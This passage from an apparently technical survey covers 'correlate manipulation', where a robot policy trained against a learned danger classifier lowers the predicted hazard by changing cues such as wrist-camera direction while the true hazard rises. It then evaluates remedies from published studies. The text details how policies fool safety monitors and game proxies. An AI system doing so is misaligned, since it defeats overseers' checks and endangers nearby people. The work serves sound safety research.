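In the table, the true hazard falls at first because backing off also scores above average and replaces some of the runs that worked close with the camera on the hand. But runs that turn the camera away increase faster. With stronger optimisation they displace both other behaviours, and the hazard ends up higher than it began. This final mixture agrees with the rule of cheapest predicted safety. An engineer who measured the true hazard early in training would see a real improvement and might stop measuring.

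In the example, the check for danger would approve the classifier if it averaged all hazardous runs together, because their mean score at the start is 0.109, below the overall mean of 0.138. The problem would appear only if runs with the camera turned away, which score 0.794, were a separate category. The engineer therefore has to divide hazardous runs by the features that the robot can change. Collecting enough hazardous runs is also difficult, because the most important ones have a hand near the blade. A simulator or a dummy hand could supply them.

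The table holds the multiplier at 1, whereas real constrained training would lower it once the policy was within budget.

These studies were done in simulators and laboratories, so they cannot show how often the problem occurs in deployed robots or vehicles. Ordinary accident reports would rarely settle that either, because a collision without a warning could come from random classifier error, an unfamiliar scene or a policy that had learned to keep the classifier's warning score low. To tell these causes apart, investigators would have to apply the test for correlate manipulation, which requires the classifier's outputs, an independent record of the hazard and runs from before the policy was trained against the classifier.

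## Remedies and how they were tested

Correlate manipulation can occur only when a classifier relies on a correlate, its training data contain too few cases in which that correlate misleads, and a policy is free to change the correlate. Researchers have tried to remove each of these conditions, mostly in work on learned rewards rather than danger classifiers.

### Reducing reliance on the correlate

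Adversarial imitation learning trains a robot from demonstrations. A classifier called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's frames from the robot's, and the robot earns more reward when its frames look like the expert's. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain why the discriminator picks up shortcuts. At first it can recognise the robot by its clumsiness. As the robot's behaviour becomes more like the expert's, the discriminator has to use other differences, such as the colour of the gripper. The reward then becomes a poor measure of how well the robot performs the task.

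Their remedy uses two constraining sets, one of expert frames and one of robot frames, that only irrelevant features can tell apart:

1. People record 100 demonstrations of the task.
2. The first 10 frames of each demonstration and of each robot episode go into the constraining sets. The task has barely begun in these frames, so they contain almost no evidence of skill.
3. The discriminator $D$ trains on ordinary expert frames $s_E$ and robot frames $s_A$ by raising $G(s_E,s_A)=\sum\big[\log D(s_E)+\log(1-D(s_A))\big]$.
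4. The software also checks the discriminator's accuracy on frames $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ from the constraining sets. If it is at least one half, training reverses the objective for those frames:

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf 1\big[\text{accuracy}\ge\tfrac12\big]\,G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A).$$

5. The robot trains on the reward $-\log(1-D(s))$.

The fourth step makes the discriminator unlearn any features that distinguish the constraining sets. Engineers don't have to list the irrelevant features, as long as those features appear in the early frames.

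In the gripper-colour test, a simulated robot learned how to lift a block from demonstrations in which the gripper was a different shade. The standard discriminator performed worse than it had with matching grippers, but the robot trained with constraining sets outperformed the demonstrators. In the distractor test, two extra blocks lay on the table, and the standard discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. When the researchers started the robot's training episodes from those positions, the standard method did much better, which confirms that the discriminator had relied on them.

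The table gives the approximate best reward, out of a possible 200, in the first 12 hours of training on the distractor task. Image augmentation means random changes to properties such as brightness, contrast and cropping.

| Discriminator | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 5 |
| With constraining sets | 180 | 10 |

Neither remedy worked alone. The signal was a learned reward, and the shortcut made it useless. The robot could not exploit the shortcut, however, because it could not repaint its gripper.

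For a danger classifier, engineers could compare early frames from runs that later became unsafe with early frames from runs that stayed safe. If most accidents happened on a dim evening shift, the lighting would already differ between the two sets, and the classifier would unlearn that cue. The wrist-camera cue, a person looking large in the image, is harder to remove because it appears only once the hand is near, so engineers would have to stage suitable frames.

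The main objection to a constraint on early frames is that those frames can also contain real warnings. In Kim and colleagues' rice task, the bottle is full from the start, which is a good reason to expect a spill. The constraint would teach the classifier to ignore how full the bottle is.

#### Invariance across environments

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, use data from several settings instead of hand-picked frames. They add a penalty for any setting in which scaling the discriminator's output up or down would improve it. For a classifier $f$ with loss $L_e$ in setting $e$, training minimises the sum over settings of

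$$L_e(f)+\rho\left(\frac{d}{dw}L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In an invented example, half of all frames are hazardous and the classifier's only input is a correlate that agrees with the hazard in a share $q_e$ of frames. If the classifier outputs log-odds of $\pm\theta$, the derivative is $\theta(\sigma(\theta)-q_e)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two workshops supply equally large sets of recordings, and the correlate agrees with the hazard in 95% of frames from the first and 80% from the second. The best single classifier for both sets has $\theta=1.95$. The derivative is about −0.15 in the first workshop, where the classifier is underconfident, and +0.15 in the second, where it is overconfident. A strong enough penalty pushes $\theta$ towards zero.

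If the correlate agrees with the hazard in 95% of frames in both workshops, $\theta=2.94$ is right for both and the penalty is zero. Recordings from a hundred workshops would not help if the wrist camera faced the hand in all of them. At least one environment must include the change that the policy will later make.

The experiments give mixed support. With one training algorithm, the penalty raised the true reward in all four simulated walking tasks and for both kinds of discriminator tested. For a four-legged robot, the reward rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the experts' 4,304, although the results varied by more than 1,200. With another algorithm, the same robot scored 26 with the penalty and 18 without it, so it hardly learned in either case. Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit in a navigation task, but the penalised version did better in only 16 of the 32 comparisons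 they list. None of the experiments used images or gave the robot a correlate it could change.

#### Stated reasons

A person who prefers one recording to another can also say why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use that reason to choose the features of a reward model. A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns the recording into a vector $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

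$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

Training makes the first part explain the preference. In the stricter version, it also pushes the remainder to give both recordings the same reward.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model, using camera images, preferred the correct recording in the picking task.

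| Reward model | Tasks trained together | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Standard | 2 | 0.870 | 0.167 |
| Standard | 4 | 0.867 | 0.533 |
| With reasons | 2 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| With reasons | 4 | 0.980 | 0.960 |

An accuracy of 0.167 means that the model usually chose the wrong cube. The reasons helped a lot, but so did the mix of tasks. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two, so training on all four raised accuracy from 0.167 to 0.533 even without reasons. All the colour tests of the method combined tasks with opposite colours. In a single task, the loss would not stop the network from encoding redness along the direction that means "larger". Similarly, the reason "the hand is within reach" would not separate reach from apparent size if the two always varied together in the recordings.

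The method does not need a reason for every comparison. In a version of the picking task without images, a model trained with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons reached an accuracy of 0.783 when colours were swapped, against 0.540 for the standard model. But the reasons were synthetic, and all the tests were in simulation. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect.

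#### Task structure

Another option is to restrict the model's inputs. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) track points on the gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions. A language model writes a short program that computes progress from how these points move, and an optimiser tunes the program's numbers on five demonstrations.

In a test of the resulting reward, a physical arm learned to open a box. After 30 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the box moved by 10 cm in each direction, and in 15 of 20 with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees. With two unfamiliar boxes, it succeeded in 18 and 17 trials. With a reward network that takes video as input, the arm succeeded 0, 2, 0 and 0 times in the same four tests.

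Xu and colleagues say that their design eliminates reward hacking. The program's score enters the reward only as a difference between successive steps, so the policy that is best under the original success signal remains the best. But this does not correct any faults in that signal, which came from a classifier in the real-robot tests.

The program also needs the objects in view. In the simulated tests, the researchers kept the gripper and objects in view whenever they moved the camera. A danger program that measured the distance from hand to tool would avoid errors caused by apparent size, but it could not measure that distance once the arm turned its wrist camera away. Engineers would have to make it treat the situation as dangerous whenever the hand was out of view.

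#### Robust training against a hidden common cause

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, change how the policy is trained but not the reward. In their driving example, a car encounters heavy traffic in daylight and little traffic at night because human activity follows the time of day. A policy that learns this pattern can fail when a special event brings heavy traffic at night.

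Their method considers a set $\mathcal U$ of possible distributions for the hidden cause $c$ and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{c\sim P}\big[\text{total reward of }\pi\big].$$

Ordinary robust training lets the environment's responses vary without regard to what causes them. Ding and colleagues prove that in some $T$-step tasks with at most one unit of reward per step, their approach improves the worst case by at least $T/8$. They also report better results than all their baselines on eight driving and manipulation tasks.

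Their model assumes that the hidden cause does not affect the reward function. If the cost comes from a classifier that wrongly labels dark scenes as dangerous, robust training still treats its output as correct. The robot may then learn to reach for the lamp in a wider range of conditions. The idea would be more useful for training the classifier itself, on scenes where brightness and traffic vary independently.

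### Bringing the policy's behaviour into the data

A classifier can also learn from states reached by the policy it trains. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tried this with a success classifier on a physical robot arm. The procedure starts with 80 images of the finished task. While the policy trains to raise the classifier's score, the system periodically picks the highest-scoring frame since the last query, and a person labels it as a success or a failure. The classifier then also trains on the labeled frame.

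The researchers requested labels for high-scoring frames because a policy exploits a success classifier through its false positives. Requesting labels for the frames with the most uncertain labels worked less well. They also tested a method that treats all the policy's own frames as failures, which needs no extra labels. The table gives success rates over 10 trials per task, with 25 label requests for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book.

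| Task | Fixed classifier | Queries only | Policy's frames as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The query rule needs to change for danger classifiers. The direct equivalent would be to ask a person about the frames with the lowest predicted danger. In the wrist-camera example, those are the frames in which the arm has backed off, so the person might never see a frame with the camera turned away. Ranking frames by the policy's own objective would find them, because turning the camera away scores highest at a multiplier of 1. To judge them, the person would also need another view of the workspace.

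#### Whether retraining only moves the exploit

Suppose engineers add 75 labeled frames, all hazardous, of the arm working close with its camera turned away. For that pair of readings, the data then contain 84 hazardous frames out of 160 instead of 9 out of 85, so the predicted hazard rises from 0.106 to 0.525. With a budget of 0.15, the best policy turns the camera away 28% of the time and backs off otherwise. The true hazard falls from 100% to 28%, which is still almost twice the budget.

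More labels of the same kind would close that gap, but if the classifier also relied on the bend of the elbow, the policy could start changing that instead. Repeated retraining works if the engineers can keep supplying labels until the policy has no correlates left to change.

Singh and colleagues show that this can happen, at least for a success classifier and a few hours of robot training. Queries alone may not be enough, since 75 of them led to no successes in the book task. They did not trace individual exploits, so the policy may have moved from one to another or simply had a poor reward to learn from. In the Atari experiment, correcting wrong labels ended one exploit, but no comparison isolated the effect of the correction.

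Treating all the policy's frames as failures requires no labels, but a danger classifier trained the same way would mark every new behaviour as unsafe, including better ways of keeping clear of the hand.

#### Interventions that break the correlation

Queries reveal an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) instead train an agent to look for situations that contradict a learned causal model. In their grid world, the agent collects keys, opens chests and eats food to stay alive. It usually has a key when it reaches the food, so keys appear as a cause of better health in a simple causal model.

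Of the several rewards tested for finding counterexamples to the model, the most successful equals the model's prediction error, so the agent gets more reward wherever the model is wrong. The agent learns to use up its key before eating, and the model trains on the new data. In a larger world with randomly placed items, the method never found the correct causal graph without interventions, and it did better with more of them.

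A less successful version rewarded the agent for changing one feature while keeping the others the same. The researchers tried to enforce this by penalising changes in the features' averages and variances, but the agent found a new way to produce the same statistics, satisfying the penalty in a way they hadn't intended.

The model in this study predicts features of a game rather than danger, so a wrong experiment harms nobody. Near a robot, the useful experiment is to put a hand that looks small within reach, which is dangerous. Engineers therefore need to simulate or stage such frames to raise the example's prediction of 0.106. They can safely record a person who looks large while standing out of reach, but those frames would leave the prediction unchanged.

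### Limiting the policy

If the classifier stays imperfect, engineers can keep the policy close to behaviour on which the classifier is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the distance between the states that the new policy visits and those that a reference policy visits. They measure it with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\sum_s\frac{\mu_\pi(s)^2}{\mu_0(s)}-1,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ and $\mu_0(s)$ are the shares of time that the new and reference policies spend in state $s$.

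They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Written for costs, with $\Delta$ for the fall in average cost compared with the reference policy, the bound is

$$\frac{\Delta_c}{\sigma_c}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\hat c}}{\sigma_{\hat c}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and true cost under the reference policy, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_{\hat c}$ are the standard deviations of true and predicted cost. The derivation starts by standardising both costs and writing predicted cost as $r$ times true cost plus an error. Under the reference policy, the error has variance $1-r^2$ and is uncorrelated with true cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the matching penalty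 strength as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy, so a less reliable proxy calls for a stronger penalty.

In the wrist-camera recordings, $r$ is 0.92. The table applies the bound to two policies that each do one thing all the time.

| Policy | Share of its state in the recordings | $\chi^2$ | Fall in predicted cost | Guaranteed fall in true cost | Actual change in true cost |
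|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back off | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.199 | 0.118 | Falls by 0.2 |
| Work close, camera turned away | 0.9% | 110 | 0.094 | None | Rises by 0.8 |

The recordings contain only 9 frames in which the hand is within reach, the sensor reads correctly and the person looks small. A policy that spends all its time in such states is very far from the reference, so the penalty outweighs the small fall in predicted cost.

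In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, penalising a policy for visiting different states from the reference policy improved true reward in every test environment. Penalising differences in actions, the more common method, was hard to tune in some of them. The two measures can differ widely. For example, the robot arm could turn its wrist once and then copy the reference policy's actions, which would barely change its actions overall but would change every camera image after the turn.

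These experiments used proxy rewards. In the camera example, the reference policy is hazardous 20% of the time, so staying close to it preserves some of that hazard. The penalty also discourages safe behaviour that the reference never showed. Distance from the reference alone doesn't identify a bad policy, since it was about the same for the flawed and the true reward in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments.

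#### Penalties on concealment

Engineers who already know how a policy might cheat can penalise that behaviour directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this with a simulated cleaning robot. The robot is meant to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but it is rewarded for every cell that doesn't look dirty to a sensor. It can earn this reward by covering dirt with a rug or by picking dirt up and never delivering it.

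The study's cost counts exactly these two manipulations, and each one loses the robot two points. For every episode,

$$\text{gain on the sensor}=\text{pieces delivered}+\text{cost}.$$

If a hard limit kept the cost at or below $K$, the number of pieces delivered would always be at least the sensor's gain minus $K$. The experiment used the fixed penalty and did not test the hard limit.

The trained robot covered two pieces and delivered none without the penalty, but covered none and delivered two of the four with it. Osei says the final policy also abandoned no pieces, but the reported figures are a sensor gain of 3, 2 deliveries and a cost of 1. The robot used no rugs, so the remaining cost must be a piece it was still carrying at the end.

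The penalty alone was not enough. Demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch, and when an earlier version lost them from memory, deliveries fell back towards the level seen without the penalty. The test used only one layout and a hand-written sensor reward, with no learned classifier.

In the camera example, a penalty above about 0.44 for each step with the camera turned away would remove that behaviour from the best policy at any budget, as would fixing the camera on the hand. But the penalty covers only the manipulation someone listed. If the arm could also hold a part in front of the lens, it would lower the predicted danger again without incurring the penalty.

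#### Uncertainty-aware filters

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, avoid listing failures in advance by treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Their filter extends the one by Nakamura and colleagues. Several networks predict the next state, and their disagreement $u$ measures how little the model knows about an action. The researchers set a limit $\epsilon$ on this disagreement by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. They then replace the danger classifier's score $\ell(z)$ with

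$$\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new score is negative if the classifier predicts failure or the networks disagree too much.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
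| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Danger classifier only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Danger classifier and uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty term reduced failures by a third but replaced five times as many actions. This is direct evidence about a danger classifier, though the filter had no cost budget. The term would probably help against policies that reach states unlike any in the recordings, as Tien and colleagues' arm did when it spun much faster than the recorded ones.

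A manipulated state, however, can look ordinary. The wrist-camera recordings contain 85 frames with the same readings as when the arm turns its camera away, and most of them are safe. Classifiers trained on different random samples of the recordings would all give such frames a low danger score, typically differing by only about 0.03, because they share the same shortcut. Disagreement between classifiers reveals where data are lacking, so it would not expose this error, which comes from data that are present but misleading.

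Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation, and their method assumes that no visual distractions appear during operation. Their measure reflects how well the model predicts the next state, so it could stay low even if the danger label were wrong. More information about the hazard would help in such cases, as infrared supervision did for Kim and colleagues' wax filter.

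### The remedies compared

None of these tests trained a policy against a learned danger classifier under a cost budget and then checked whether the remedy stopped the policy from manipulating the correlate. Luo and colleagues came closer to testing an exploit directly, with their re-rendered frames and pre-training check, but they did so for task rewards.

| Remedy | Link it cuts | What engineers must know beforehand | Evidence | Tested on a danger classifier under a constraint? |
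|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraining sets | Correlate to prediction | Frames that differ only in irrelevant features | Żołna and colleagues: reward of about 180 against 30 with distractors | No, imitation reward |
| Invariance across environments | Correlate to prediction | Environments in which the correlation differs | Ovinnikov and Buhmann: gains in walking tasks, mixed results in navigation | No, imitation reward |
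| Stated reasons | Correlate to prediction | Why one recording is better | Hwang and colleagues: accuracy of 0.960 against 0.533 with swapped colours | No, reward from preferences |
| Task structure | Correlate to prediction | Which objects matter, and that they stay visible | Xu and colleagues: 15 to 19 successes in 20 on changed versions of a real task | No, task reward |
| Robust training | Hidden common cause to policy | How far the hidden cause may vary | Ding and colleagues: a theorem and eight tasks | No, task reward assumed correct |
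| Active label queries | Gap between recordings and the policy's states | How to judge the true outcome | Singh and colleagues: 100% success on three real tasks when combined with a second method | No, success classifier |
| Correlation-breaking interventions | Correlation in the data | Which features to model, and how to experiment safely | Volodin and colleagues: correct causal graphs in small grid worlds | No, causal model of a game |
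| Closeness to a reference policy | Policy to unfamiliar states | An acceptable reference policy and the proxy's reliability | Laidlaw and colleagues: a bound, and higher true reward in every test environment | No, proxy reward |
| Concealment penalty | Policy to a listed manipulation | Every manipulation, and how to detect it | Osei: 2 of 4 pieces delivered instead of 0 | No, hand-written proxy and penalty |
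| Uncertainty-aware filter | Policy to unfamiliar states | Recordings that represent normal operation | Seo and colleagues: failures down from 30% to 20% | Partly: danger classifier in a filter, no cost budget |
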